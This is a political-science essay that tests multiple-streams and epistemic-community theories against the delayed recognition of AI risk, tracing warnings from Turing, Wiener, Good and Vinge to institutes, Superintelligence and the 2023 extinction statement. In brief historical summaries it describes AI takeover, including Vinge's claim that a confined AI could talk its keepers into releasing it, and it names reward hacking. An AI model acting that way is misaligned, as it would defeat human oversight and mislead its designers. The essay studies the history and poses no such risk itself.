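# Do agenda-setting theories explain the late recognition of AI risk? Tests against citations, news coverage, conference programmes and archives

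## The early warnings and what counts as late recognition

AI risk is the danger that advanced artificial intelligence escapes human control or causes a catastrophe for humanity as a whole. Mathematicians were warning of it in public by the early 1950s, when only a handful of electronic computers existed. An organised research field appeared only after 2000, and governments took up the issue only in the 2020s. Delayed recognition here means the time between the first published warnings and when a field or a government treats the issue as a serious problem.

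Political scientists study gaps of this kind as part of agenda-setting. An agenda is the short list of problems that a body such as a government, the press or a research field takes seriously at a given time. Most problems, including many real ones, are not on it. People often use two theories from this literature, multiple streams and epistemic communities, to explain why AI risk was recognised late. We need to establish the facts before we can tell whether these theories explain the delay or only describe it in different terms.

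### What the early texts warned of

The British mathematician Alan Turing gave his warning in a talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), for a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. He argued that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip human powers. They would not die, and they could improve their thinking by talking to one another, so people should expect them to take control at some stage. He took the idea of machines taking control from *Erewhon*, written decades earlier by the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler.

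Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, had founded cybernetics, the study of communication and control in animals and machines. His 1960 article in *Science*, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, gives two warnings. The first is that people may be able in principle to understand everything a machine does, but not until long after it has finished, when their criticism is too late to matter. Wiener cited checkers programs that learned from play and could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of training. The second is that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want. For example, a bottle factory set to maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles, and a machine that learned strategy from a badly scored war game could win on points at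 the cost of national survival.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good, is the text that later writers quote most readily. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any man, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

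That proviso is most of the warning. Good opens by stating that human survival depends on building the machine early. He conceded that the human race might become redundant and that the machine's enormous value could be positive or negative, but he put the odds of its arrival within the twentieth century at better than even and plainly hoped for it. A reader in 1965 could have understood him correctly and come away with a research programme and no particular alarm.

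Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the warning explicit in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years, said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and listed the physical extinction of humanity among the possible results. He thought confinement would fail because a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would eventually give them "helpful advice" that incidentally set it free. He thought built-in rules would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine weaker, and competition would favour the stronger, more dangerous machines. Vinge quoted Good at length and complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his idea.

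### Organisations, a book and a statement

The usual chronology of institutions starts in 2000 with the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which has called itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2012. MIRI lists its founders as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins, and says their original goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In his early writing for the institute, Yudkowsky already supposed that the first self-improving AI might hold nearly absolute physical power over the world, and asked how to make it "Friendly". Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, report that the institute later gave up trying to speed up AI and turned to safety problems, but they cannot say exactly when.

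The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years, and it ran until April 2024. AI was one of its many subjects, alongside human enhancement and the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. The institute's web page about its closure describes "a precarious existence at the margins of a single philosophy department". Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* received a fair amount of press coverage, and Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it. Burden and colleagues think this publicity may have contributed to the growth in research and funding that followed.

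On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A preamble, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quoted the same day, said that people could find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale AI risks, records that within about two weeks President Biden and Prime Minister Sunak had agreed to work together on AI safety, and that their announcement cited the warning.

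### How long was the delay?

The answer depends on what recognition means, and the word has at least four meanings here.

Recognition can mean that somebody outside the author's circle hears the warning and responds, even if only to dismiss it. By that test there was hardly any delay. Turing's programme followed each talk with a panel discussion. Wiener deliberately sought an audience, and IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) quotes his account of moving from the greatest secrecy to "a position of the greatest publicity". About three years after his book *Cybernetics* appeared in 1948, TIME's *Science: Come the Revolution* described him as a prophet to whom hard-headed businessmen listened. That is good evidence of Wiener's fame but rather weak evidence that anyone took in the danger, because the revolution the businessmen agreed with was automation. Wiener's complaint of 1960 is better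 evidence that people had heard the warning. He wrote that many had "pooh-poohed" the dangers of machines and flatly contradicted Butler's prediction of a takeover, which they could hardly have done without having heard of it.

Good found it curious that writers outside science fiction so seldom made his point. The two remarks are compatible, because the general fear of machines taking control was familiar by 1960 but the specific argument about self-improvement was not.

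Recognition can also mean that later authors cite a text and build on it. Vinge did this with Good's paper in 1993, so its first substantial use came no more than 28 years after publication. A single quotation is a weak test of recognition, though. Citation counts can show whether Good's paper was a sleeping beauty, a publication that is little cited for years and then cited heavily.

A third meaning of recognition is that a research field exists, with institutions and people employed to work on the problem. The Singularity Institute was founded 35 years after Good's paper. If an organisation set up to accelerate AI doesn't count, the delay is 40 years, to the founding of the Oxford institute. Burden and colleagues say formal work began in the 2000s, with a few people using decision theory. They date a broader and more empirical field from shortly after *Superintelligence*, which makes the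 delay 49 years or slightly more.

The last milestone is a place on a government's agenda. The first clear case in this chronology is the exchange between Biden and Sunak in June 2023, 58 years after Good. A more generous count could stop at 53 years, because Critch and Russell quote Xi Jinping telling a conference in 2018 to make sure that AI is "safe, reliable and controllable". But that phrase could apply to a faulty factory robot as well as to a superintelligence beyond human control. The European Union's proposed AI Act and the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, from the following few years, dealt mainly with safety and rights in the ordinary sense.

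| Meaning of recognition | Event taken as the marker | Years after Good's paper (1965) |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | Wiener complains that many people dismiss the danger (1960) | none |
| Cited | Vinge quotes Good at length (1993) | 28 at most |
| Research field | Singularity Institute (2000) | 35 |
| | Future of Humanity Institute (2005) | 40 |
| | *Superintelligence* (2014) | 49 |
| Government agenda | Xi's conference message (2018) | 53 |
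| | Biden and Sunak cite the extinction warning (2023) | 58 |

The delay therefore ranges from zero to 58 years, and it also depends on the chosen starting date. Counting from Turing's talk adds 14 years to every figure after the first row. When Good introduced the intelligence explosion, he referred readers to a book review he had published in 1951 and a research report he had written for IBM in 1959.

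Whether a response was late also depends on when the danger was expected or possible, not just on how long the response took. Good thought the machine would probably arrive before 2001, so by his forecast a first organisation in 2000 left very little time to prepare. Vinge's forecast ran from 2005 to 2030, so by his the governments of 2023 were late but still within the period in which he expected the event. If the danger could not have materialised before the 2020s whatever anyone did, then all that was lost in most of the 58 years was time that researchers might have spent preparing.

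### The explanations on offer

In his multiple streams theory, the American political scientist John Kingdon argued that an issue reaches the agenda when a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics come together during a short period called a policy window. A committed advocate, or policy entrepreneur, often brings them together. On this account, AI risk reached the agenda late because nobody joined the three until about 2023.

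The political scientist Peter Haas defines an epistemic community as a network of recognised experts who share values, causal beliefs, tests of validity and a policy aim. On this account, early warnings came from scattered individuals, and governments listened once such a network backed the warnings.

The capability account is simpler and doesn't rely on political science. On this account, attention to AI risk follows progress in AI systems, regardless of who organises or campaigns, and people ignored the danger until machines became impressive.

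According to the no-delay account, people noticed the early warnings and discounted them for stated reasons, so there was no failure of attention to explain.

Later critics did not invent either of the last two accounts. Vinge gave an early form of the capability account in 1993, when he predicted that critics of machine intelligence would get good press until hardware matched the brain, and that the idea of the singularity would gain attention as the event approached until it became commonplace. His forecast proved roughly right over the next thirty years, which should count as some evidence for the account. But it does not isolate the cause. In the same paper, Vinge also expected radical ideas of every kind to spread in months rather than decades, which would have shortened the wait whether or not machines improved.

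Burden and colleagues run into a similar difficulty when they describe the attention from *Superintelligence* and the deep learning revolution as jointly a "rallying cry" for talent and money. Deep learning, the training of large many-layered neural networks, took off in 2012, and the book came out in 2014. The capability account relies on progress in machines, whereas a book by the founder of an institute looks more like the work of a policy entrepreneur. Because the book appeared only two years after deep learning took off, the dates alone don't show how much each contributed.

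Wiener provides the best early evidence for the no-delay account, although he was arguing against the people he described. He recorded their reasoning that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and that a machine must therefore always remain open to human correction. He thought this was wrong and cited the checkers programs as evidence. Decades later the astronomer Martin Rees, in *Our Final Century*, placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe" and likened belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture. Burden and colleagues, who take AI risk seriously, call this scepticism perfectly reasonable, because the ideas did not yet have a formal framework or observations to support them.

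The account requires only that people held the reasons at the time and acted on them, even if the reasons were bad. Its main weakness is missing evidence. Wiener's critics and Rees left replies, but most scientists and officials between 1951 and 2000 presumably did not, and without a reply we cannot tell someone who weighed a warning and dropped it from someone who never heard of it.

### The charge of redescription

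Critics can object that any of these accounts is only a redescription, meaning that it relabels known events in a theory's terms and would have fitted a different course of events equally well. This objection is strongest against multiple streams.

To argue that governments acted in 2023 because a policy window had opened, an analyst has to name an ingredient that was missing earlier and give evidence of its absence other than the inaction itself. By 2015, *Superintelligence* had made the problem visible, two institutes had research programmes to offer as the solution, praise from Gates and Musk showed that the mood was favourable, and Bostrom was the policy entrepreneur. If governments had acted that year, an analyst could have used these facts to give the same explanation. No government did, and if that is the only sign that the window was shut, then saying it was shut only restates the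 inaction.

The same complaint applies to the capability account. If governments had acted in 2016, its defenders could have pointed to the program that had just beaten a world champion at Go. Unless they say beforehand how capable machines must be before attention rises, they can always credit some recent advance.

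## How multiple streams theory works and how it has fared in tests

Researchers who attribute the inaction of 2015 to a closed policy window need evidence, separate from the inaction itself, that the window was closed. Kingdon's book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) gives little guidance on how to find it. According to *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (Cairney and Jones 2016), Kingdon worked mainly from documents and 240 interviews on health and transport policy in the US federal government, and the result is a metaphor that readers can apply to almost anything. Other political scientists have since tried to turn the metaphor into conditions that researchers can check for.

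### From the garbage can to the three streams

Kingdon started from the garbage can model, which Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen published in 1972 to describe how organisations make choices. The three rejected the assumption that policymaking moves through identifiable stages, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026). In their model, problems, solutions, participants and occasions for decision often exist independently and combine unpredictably, so an organisation contains "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer".

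In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis list the features of organisations that the model fits. People in these organisations are short of time and don't know what they want until late in the process. They come and go, and nobody understands the whole procedure. They also face ambiguity, meaning that the same facts can be interpreted in different ways. One official may see AI as an engineering question while another sees it as a military or employment question. More data can reduce uncertainty, but it may not resolve this difference.

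Kingdon divided policymaking into three streams. The problem stream consists of conditions that policymakers might come to see as problems. They learn of these conditions through changes in an indicator such as the unemployment rate, feedback on an existing programme, or a focusing event, which is a sudden and visible event such as a flood. But Kingdon thought a condition becomes a problem only when people see it as one, so somebody has to persuade them.

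In the policy stream, specialists inside and outside government work out proposals. They criticise and recombine one another's ideas, and can take years to get used to them. The politics stream consists of government and parliament, interest groups, and what Kingdon called the national mood, meaning policymakers' sense of what the public thinks.

Attention can shift to a new problem overnight, but a workable proposal takes a long time to develop. Policy entrepreneurs therefore prepare their proposals in advance and wait for a policy window. Kingdon compared them to "surfers waiting for the big wave". When a window opens, they present their proposal as the answer to the problem that has people's attention, or as a fit with a new government's programme. Kingdon's followers call this joining of problem, proposal and politics "coupling".

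Kingdon expected a remedy to exist before a government noticed the danger, often because somebody had been promoting it for other reasons. This order of events is the most distinctive part of the theory, since most people would expect a government to notice a danger and then look for a remedy.

### What a researcher has to find

*From policy theory to application*, by Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, states the theory's core hypothesis that an issue is more likely to reach the agenda when a policy window opens, all three streams are ready for coupling, and a policy entrepreneur is pushing for the change. It also specifies when each condition holds and what evidence would show it.

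| Condition | When it holds | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Problem stream ready | An indicator, focusing event or feedback has drawn policymakers' attention to a condition, and someone has got them to see it as a problem | Speeches, interviews or memoirs in which policymakers say that politics must deal with it |
| Policy stream ready | At least one proposal is technically feasible, affordable, compatible with specialists' values and acceptable to decision-makers | Hearings, official papers and proceedings that show who developed the proposal and how it changed |
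| Politics stream ready | A minister or influential member of parliament actively backs the proposal and is willing to assemble a majority | Positions of government, parliament and interest groups; polls, or policymakers' own reading of the public mood |
| Policy window open | Policymakers think a problem endangers their re-election, or the government, parliament or national mood changes | Election results, changes of minister, polls, statements about electoral danger |
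| Policy entrepreneur active | Someone invests time, energy, reputation or money in moving the issue up the agenda | Talks, position papers, letters, draft bills, testimony |

Some of this evidence is easy to collect. To show that Lisa Jackson, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, was a policy entrepreneur on climate change, two researchers counted her speeches on the subject and found that she had given far more than her predecessors. Evidence about beliefs is harder to collect. Herweg and colleagues use Zohlnhöfer's study of German labour reforms as a model. Zohlnhöfer had to show that Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's government thought it would lose the next election because of unemployment, and he relied on what the head of the reform commission had said.

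These definitions help with the case of 2015. *Superintelligence* had brought the danger to the reading public's attention, but an analyst would still need to find policymakers who thought they were responsible for addressing it. Praise from Gates and Musk does not make the politics stream ready, because neither held elected office. If no minister or influential legislator was backing a proposal on AI risk that year, a condition the theory requires was missing, and a historian could check this without first knowing that governments did nothing.

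A critic could fairly say that treating an influential minister's support as a condition for reaching the agenda includes part of the outcome in the explanation. Being on the agenda means getting attention, and an issue that such a minister is working for already gets some. An analyst can reduce this overlap by showing that the minister's support came first and that wider attention followed after a measurable delay.

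The window condition has the opposite weakness of being too easy to meet. Between the start of 2015 and the end of 2022, Britain held three general elections and had four new prime ministers, and any of these changes could have opened a window under the table's definition. Rishi Sunak's arrival in office in October 2022 could count as the window before June 2023, but the streams or the entrepreneurs would then have to explain why the earlier windows did not put AI risk on the agenda.

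Coupling is the least developed part of the theory. Herweg and colleagues concede that studies either treat it as a black box or summarise it only implicitly. They cite a study of daily physical activity in schools in the Canadian province of Alberta, which describes the streams in detail but covers the coupling in about a sentence, saying that a physician who believed in exercise became minister of learning and used his power to connect the two. That may well be what happened, but it is hard to see what evidence would have shown otherwise.

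### The objection that the theory cannot fail

The political scientist Paul Sabatier complained in 2007 that multiple streams was difficult to falsify because it lacked explicit hypotheses and its structure was fluid. Other critics have called it a *deus ex machina* that analysts bring in after the event. Cairney and Jones, who mostly admire the theory, explain these problems by noting that it takes unusually little work to apply. A researcher can read one book, or a couple of its chapters, and produce a publishable case study without a codebook or a hypothesis.

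The best count of the results is *A River Runs Through It* (2016), a meta-review by Michael D. Jones and colleagues. Of 1,933 publications since 2000 that cited the theory, they found only 311 that applied it, and 88% of those used qualitative methods alone. Cairney and Jones report that just 34% of the 311 discussed all five of the theory's main concepts, 80 stated a research question, and 39 had clearly stated hypotheses. Another 31 added new concepts or subcomponents.

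Two authors who discuss the same concept may not mean the same thing by it. The meta-review concluded that analysts used the same terms but did not always define them the same way. A separate review of work on the European Union found that every application had defined the politics stream differently. An author whose case did not fit the theory could adjust a definition until it did, so three hundred successful applications are weak evidence that the theory is true.

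The best studies may be good even if the average one is poor. To check this, Cairney and Jones read 41 articles, mainly from a list that Nikolaos Zahariadis, one of the theory's leading developers, had compiled to illustrate research using it. Only three tested hypotheses, and one of those tested rather broad "propositions". Fifteen revised the theory to suit a new kind of setting. Another five revised it so much that Cairney and Jones found the result difficult to compare with the original.

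Defenders have mostly conceded the point and tried to repair the theory. In 2015 Herweg, Christian Huß and Zohlnhöfer argued that a condition is much more likely to win policymakers' attention if it threatens their re-election, which gives analysts something to check besides the attention itself. They also gave government and parliament priority over interest groups and public mood in the politics stream, and separated getting an issue onto the agenda from later finding a majority for a decision. This effort to repair the theory also produced the explicit core hypothesis and the 2024 guide by DeLeo and colleagues, which collects shared hypotheses and recommended measures.

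These repairs answer Sabatier's first charge by supplying a hypothesis, but they help less if few people use them. DeLeo and colleagues repeated the meta-review's search for 2014 to 2022 and found 3,459 articles citing the theory, of which 334 said in their abstracts that they applied, tested or examined it. That is about one in ten, compared with one in six in the earlier period, although the two teams may have filtered articles slightly differently. Cairney (2024), in *Kingdon's multiple streams framework*, expects added direction and rigour to appeal to a small core group but not to the much larger number of occasional users. Nearly all the people who explain AI policy in terms of "windows" are occasional users, so a reader may need to ask which version of the theory they mean.

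### What the tests found

Some researchers have run tests that could refute parts of the theory, with mixed results. Scott Robinson and Warren Eller surveyed people involved in preventing violence in Texas schools and found that the same people helped define the problem and devise solutions. That contradicts the assumption that the problem and policy streams are separate. Michael Howlett used Canadian data to compare kinds of window and found that routine ones, which follow regular events such as elections, are far more common than random ones. His result supports Kingdon, but it also confirms that analysts who look for a window can usually find one easily.

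The most complete recent attempt to test the theory is DeLeo and Chow's *Testing the Multiple Streams Framework in US State Legislatures* (2024), which covers one state, Massachusetts, and one issue, adaptation to climate change. They measured attention using State House News Service, an independent wire service that covers the state government's proceedings from start to finish. They estimated the effect of each of the three streams on agenda change with a negative binomial regression, a statistical model for counts that vary more than independent random events would. They then examined windows, coupling and entrepreneurs by process tracing, looking within a single case for the evidence that each causal step should have left.

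They found that changes in the politics stream, specifically the election of a Republican governor, drove most of the agenda change, and they concluded that very few of the theory's assumptions needed relaxing. The first finding fits the theory's claim that a change of government opens a window, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that new governors have new priorities. Kingdon's theory is distinctive because it claims that several conditions must come together. The study's evidence on this comes from its qualitative half, and from one state.

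*Using the Multiple Streams Framework to Connect Policy Adoption to Implementation* (2022) comes closer to testing the combination of conditions. It tests hypotheses about the conditional effects of the streams, using 20 years of data on how American states implemented federal environmental policy. Because the study measures what governments produce rather than which problems they take seriously, it bears only indirectly on delayed recognition.

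The most useful precedent for AI risk is probably an older study that covered failures as well as success. Zahariadis studied the 1993 privatisation of British Rail by examining four political windows and two problem windows between 1974 and 1992. He compared failed couplings with successful ones and found that the policy entrepreneurs' position and strategy mattered a great deal. Another study traced the failure of a proposed national sales tax for education under President Nixon to the state of the politics stream.

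Herweg and colleagues regret that so few studies look at agendas that stayed the same, since the core hypothesis also implies that an open policy window will usually not change the agenda if a stream isn't ready or no policy entrepreneur is at work. The decades after Turing's talk are a long series of such non-events. Most accounts of AI policy start from when governments acted and work backwards, so they leave out most of the evidence.

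### Moving the theory to a research field

The tests so far cover only governments' delay in recognising AI risk. Scientists also took decades to organise a field around it, and Kingdon did not write about scientific fields.

*Travelling Far and Wide?* (Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer, 2022) shows a respectable way to apply the theory in a new setting. It adapts the theory to autocracies, which lack contested elections and typically censor the press. The paper goes through the assumptions, the streams and the policy window, considers what would still hold, and offers new hypotheses where something has to change. For example, officials under a dictator have good reason to hide problems that the government caused, so the paper predicts that people will be more likely to raise an alarm about conditions that past policy did not produce. This prediction is testable because a researcher could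 find the reverse.

A research field is in one respect closer to the theory's original setting than a dictatorship is, because Cohen, March and Olsen first studied universities. But a university is an organisation with meetings, budgets and people entitled to decide, and a field as a whole has no such people. Its agenda is the sum of what thousands of researchers choose to work on, what funders pay for, and what editors, conference committees and heads of department accept. The closest equivalent to a minister is someone who controls money, posts or space on a conference programme, so an analyst would have to identify those people and study their decisions one by one.

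The politics stream would then consist of these gatekeepers, with the companies and professional societies that lobby them taking the place of interest groups. The national mood would become the prevailing opinion about which subjects are respectable. Using the number of people publishing on AI risk as evidence of a favourable mood would be circular, because the growth in publishing is what the theory is supposed to explain. Surveys or private letters from before that growth would be better evidence.

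Research fields have no elections, but they do have datable changes of control, such as a new foundation, director or programme chair, which could serve as political windows. Problem windows are harder to handle, because the obvious focusing event for AI researchers is a machine doing something startling. If an analyst counts such events, every observation that supports multiple streams theory will also support the capability account, and vice versa. To keep the two apart, the analyst has to hold that a startling result will not shift the field's attention unless a prepared line of research and a willing gatekeeper are also present.

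The policy stream transfers fairly well from legislation to research, where it would contain methods that researchers could use and publish instead of bills. Burden and colleagues remark that the early ideas lacked a formal framework or observations. In multiple streams theory, this would mean that the policy stream was not ready, and the dates of the first workable methods could show whether that is right.

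Entrepreneurs are also easy to find. Bostrom, for example, described the danger, proposed research on it and founded an institute that employed people to do the research. When one person supplies the problem, the solution and the jobs, there are hardly three independent streams for an entrepreneur to join. Robinson and Eller's result from Texas suggests that this difficulty is not limited to science. Herweg and colleagues' paper on autocracies responds by treating independence as a "conceptual device", so the streams need only behave as if they were independent. That protects the framework but makes it harder to test, because Robinson and Eller's finding no longer counts against it.

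Other adjustments also make the theory harder to test. In a study of China that Cairney and Jones discuss, Xufeng Zhu found that a proposal's technical infeasibility helped to bring about change, which nearly contradicts Kingdon's view that infeasible proposals are discarded in the policy stream. In *Multiple Partial Couplings in the Multiple Streams Framework*, Dolan (2021) argues from a detailed case on climate adaptation that entrepreneurs can join the streams through several partial couplings. She may be right about her case, but an analyst of AI risk could fit the theory to almost any history if allowed to use partial couplings without limit, count any grant or striking result as a window, and assume that the streams are independent whatever the evidence.

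A stricter version of the theory could still be tested. It would define in advance who the gatekeepers are, which changes count as windows and what makes a method workable. It would then predict that a field seldom grows while the same people control the money and the programmes, or before anyone has a method to offer. Growth under either condition is possible, and a historian could identify it.

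### Four predictions about AI risk

The first prediction is that, if multiple streams theory explains the British government's inaction on AI risk from 2015 to 2022, papers from around each of the three elections and four changes of prime minister should show that a condition was missing. For example, there may have been no minister who backed a proposal, or no proposal that officials thought workable. The core hypothesis is about likelihood, so one counterexample would not refute it. But if all the conditions were in place on three or four of the seven occasions and the government still did not act, the theory would be wrong about this case.

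A second test uses the theory's claim that solutions are developed before a problem gets attention. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced language models to a mass public, on 30 November 2022. If the theory is right, the main measures on AI risk that the British and American governments adopted during 2023 should have recognisable drafts from before that date, and documents should show policy entrepreneurs bringing those drafts to officials. If civil servants devised the measures from scratch in spring 2023, Kingdon's order of events is wrong here, and the capability account would explain the episode more simply.

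In the coming years, comparing countries will offer a cleaner test, because much the same AI systems are available in most democracies. If capability alone drives attention, their governments should take up AI risk at roughly the same time. If multiple streams theory is right, the timing should depend on national politics. Among democracies that had not taken up the issue by October 2026, most of those that do so before the end of 2030 should act when a minister already backs a prepared proposal, and within a year of either a change of government or a scare that ministers thought could lose them votes. Researchers would need to record the state of each country's streams beforehand. The core hypothesis fails if governments that lack one of the theory's conditions act just as often as those that meet them all.

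The last prediction applies the stricter version of the theory to machine-learning research between 2012 and 2022. The number of workshops and papers on AI risk at the main conferences should have risen in steps. Each step should have come within about two years of new dedicated funding or the arrival of a sympathetic organiser, and after someone had published a method that others could use. The prediction would be less credible if the number rose just as closely behind striking advances in AI when neither the funders nor the organisers had changed.

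## What an epistemic community is and whether AI risk had one

Multiple streams theory leaves open whom ministers believe. Mukherjee and Howlett (2015), in *Who Is a Stream?*, complain that Kingdon never made clear which people make up each stream. They assign the problem stream to epistemic communities, whose experts define what is wrong, while other groups promote particular policy tools and political coalitions fight over what to adopt. In this scheme, a community could convince everyone that AI was dangerous and still see no policy adopted because it lacked a remedy or a political sponsor. Haas claimed more influence for experts, arguing that they can change what a government believes its own interests are.

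### Haas's definition and the chain of causes

Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a subject and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers can use. The members may come from different disciplines, but they share four things:

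1. values that give them a reason to act
2. causal beliefs about what produces the problem, and so about which policies would help
3. tests of validity, meaning agreed ways of deciding whether a claim in their field is true
4. a policy aim, which they presumably pursue because they think people will be better off for it

For the ozone layer, one of the cases in the special issue, an epistemic community would consist of scientists who wanted to prevent the harm, thought certain industrial gases were destroying ozone, agreed on which measurements could show it, and wanted governments to restrict the gases. Haas wrote that a general faith in scientific method is not enough, because people who have it can still interpret ambiguous data differently. By that standard, machine-learning researchers as a profession are not an epistemic community, whatever they think of AI risk.

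Haas's chain of causes starts with uncertain officials, who can only partly estimate the consequences of the problems they face and need someone to interpret the facts. As their demand for advice grows, networks of specialists emerge and multiply. Officials consult the specialists and give them responsibilities. Some specialists gain power inside ministries and international secretariats, where their views become routine. He added that officials often do not notice how little they understand until a crisis shocks them into asking for help, although a community's own findings can have the same effect.

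In Haas's theory, demand comes before the network. If nobody in government was asking about machine takeover in 1965, we would therefore expect no epistemic community, and its absence would result from official indifference rather than cause it.

### Studies of winners

Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most research on epistemic communities had looked narrowly at groups of scientists and at single cases. Löblová (2016), in *Halted Diffusion*, adds that the experts had clearly shaped policy in nearly all of these cases, so the literature tends to overestimate their influence. Researchers who study only successful communities miss cases where an equally good one failed or a government acted without one.

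Haas saw the problem, and his contributors were more careful about it than most later researchers. They set out to compare policymakers' beliefs over time, and to compare countries that had an active expert community with countries that did not. One contributor, John Ikenberry, described a limiting case from post-war economic planning, where experts could agree only in areas away from political fights.

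Researchers can also go wrong in how they identify an epistemic community. The easy way is to start from a policy and call the people behind it an epistemic community. Since almost every policy has some experts behind it, this method finds a community wherever a policy was adopted and misses the groups that nobody listened to.

### An expert community that failed

Löblová tried to correct both faults in part of her thesis, which she published in 2018 as *When Epistemic Communities Fail*. She compared Poland and the Czech Republic, where similar groups of experts wanted a public agency for health technology assessment. This means weighing medical, economic and ethical evidence on whether a health system should pay for a treatment. Poland set up an agency in 2005. The Czech government debated the idea between 2011 and 2013, but no agency was created. Löblová drew on interviews with 66 people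 and divided Haas's chain into four steps: a community forms, promotes its policy, gains power in the bureaucracy, and convinces the people who decide.

The two groups were very similar. Nearly all her interviewees in each country named the same ten or so people as crucial. Both groups ran courses and conferences for officials. In Poland a leading advocate, Rafał Niżankowski, became deputy health minister in 2004, and in the Czech Republic Pavel Vepřek became an adviser to the health minister in 2011. Both groups convinced their minister. The Czech government fell in June 2013, and later ministers dropped the idea, though they had no objection to it. Poland's government also changed, a month after its minister signed the order, but the new minister continued with the agency.

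Löblová attributes experts' access to officials' demand for their help. Haas thought that uncertainty drove officials to experts, but Löblová found that the Polish ministry listened to them on fairly routine business because it had two pressing problems that an agency might solve. A 2004 Constitutional Court ruling had made it urgent to define what treatment patients were entitled to, and the European Commission was considering action against Poland for failing to decide on new medicines. In Löblová's account, the later Czech ministers felt no such need, and the experts lost their access.

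This improves on a literature of successes, though two countries make a small sample. The evidence of Polish demand is good because the court ruling and the Commission's pressure can be dated independently of the agency. The Czech evidence is weaker. A government fell at a bad moment, and "no demand" may mean little more than that the next ministers had other priorities. Löblová also looked for official papers that repeated the experts' arguments, as a sign that persuasion had worked. She found written evidence of this in the Czech Republic, where the agency failed, but for Poland she had to rely on what people told her.

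### AI risk at three dates

Haas's definition includes recognised expertise as well as the four shared items, so an analyst has five things to look for.

| Requirement | Evidence that would show it | About 1965 | 2005 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised expertise | Posts, prizes and official invitations from people outside the network | Yes, but as individuals and for other work | Very little | Yes, for the best-known signatories |
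| Shared values | The same reasons for acting in several authors' texts | Doubtful | Largely | Yes, on preventing extinction |
| Shared causal beliefs | The same steps from machine to catastrophe in several authors' texts | In part | Largely, among a few people | Among core members |
| Shared tests of validity | Agreement on which results would settle a dispute | No sign | Little sign | In part |
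| Common policy aim | Joint proposals or testimony | No sign | No sign | Thin |

By the time Good's paper appeared in 1965, Turing and Wiener were both dead. The early authors' causal beliefs did overlap. In a 1960 passage quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, Wiener thought "the dominance of the machine" came nearer as machines became more efficient, and Good also expected the danger to grow with machines' abilities. But Wiener urged caution, while Good wanted an ultraintelligent machine built soon. To show that a community existed by then, a historian would need to find a committee, a joint memorandum, or letters in which several worried scientists agreed on one remedy.

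By 2005 there was a network that included two institutes and a few paid staff. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) and *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) both trace AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who shared a concern for humanity's survival and a belief that advanced AI could end it. They had little else on Haas's list of what defines an epistemic community. Their ideas still had no formal framework and little standing with outsiders such as Rees. It isn't clear that the two institutes had the same aim, since the Singularity Institute had set out to speed up AI. A joint submission asking a government for a particular measure would be evidence of a shared policy aim. Referees' reports that applied one standard to everybody's arguments would be evidence of shared tests of validity.

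Most of what was missing arrived in the following decade. *Mind the Gap!* credits the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with turning philosophical worries into a technical agenda of five problems. One was reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated objective without doing what its designers wanted. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) describes a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico and a 2017 conference at Asilomar that produced principles signed by several thousand AI researchers. It also reports that the AI community contributed to more than 30 national and international AI strategies. AI researchers therefore had some access to governments well before 2023, although most of them did not specialise in AI risk and the strategies covered much else. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) still called AI safety a "nascent research community", with no independent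 conference and ongoing debates over whether and when its concerns would materialise.

The 2023 extinction statement expressed a shared value, and signatories such as Hinton and Bengio had recognised expertise. But it named no policy measure, so signing it is weak evidence of a common policy aim. Submissions to the British and American governments that year would be better evidence if most of the experts asked for the same thing.

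The tests of validity are still in dispute. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code of research standards to counter the field's reliance on trust and reputation. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers built their own intellectual ecosystem and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks. Members also disagree about what the field is for. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the obvious definition, research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, clashes with how people in the field talk about their work.

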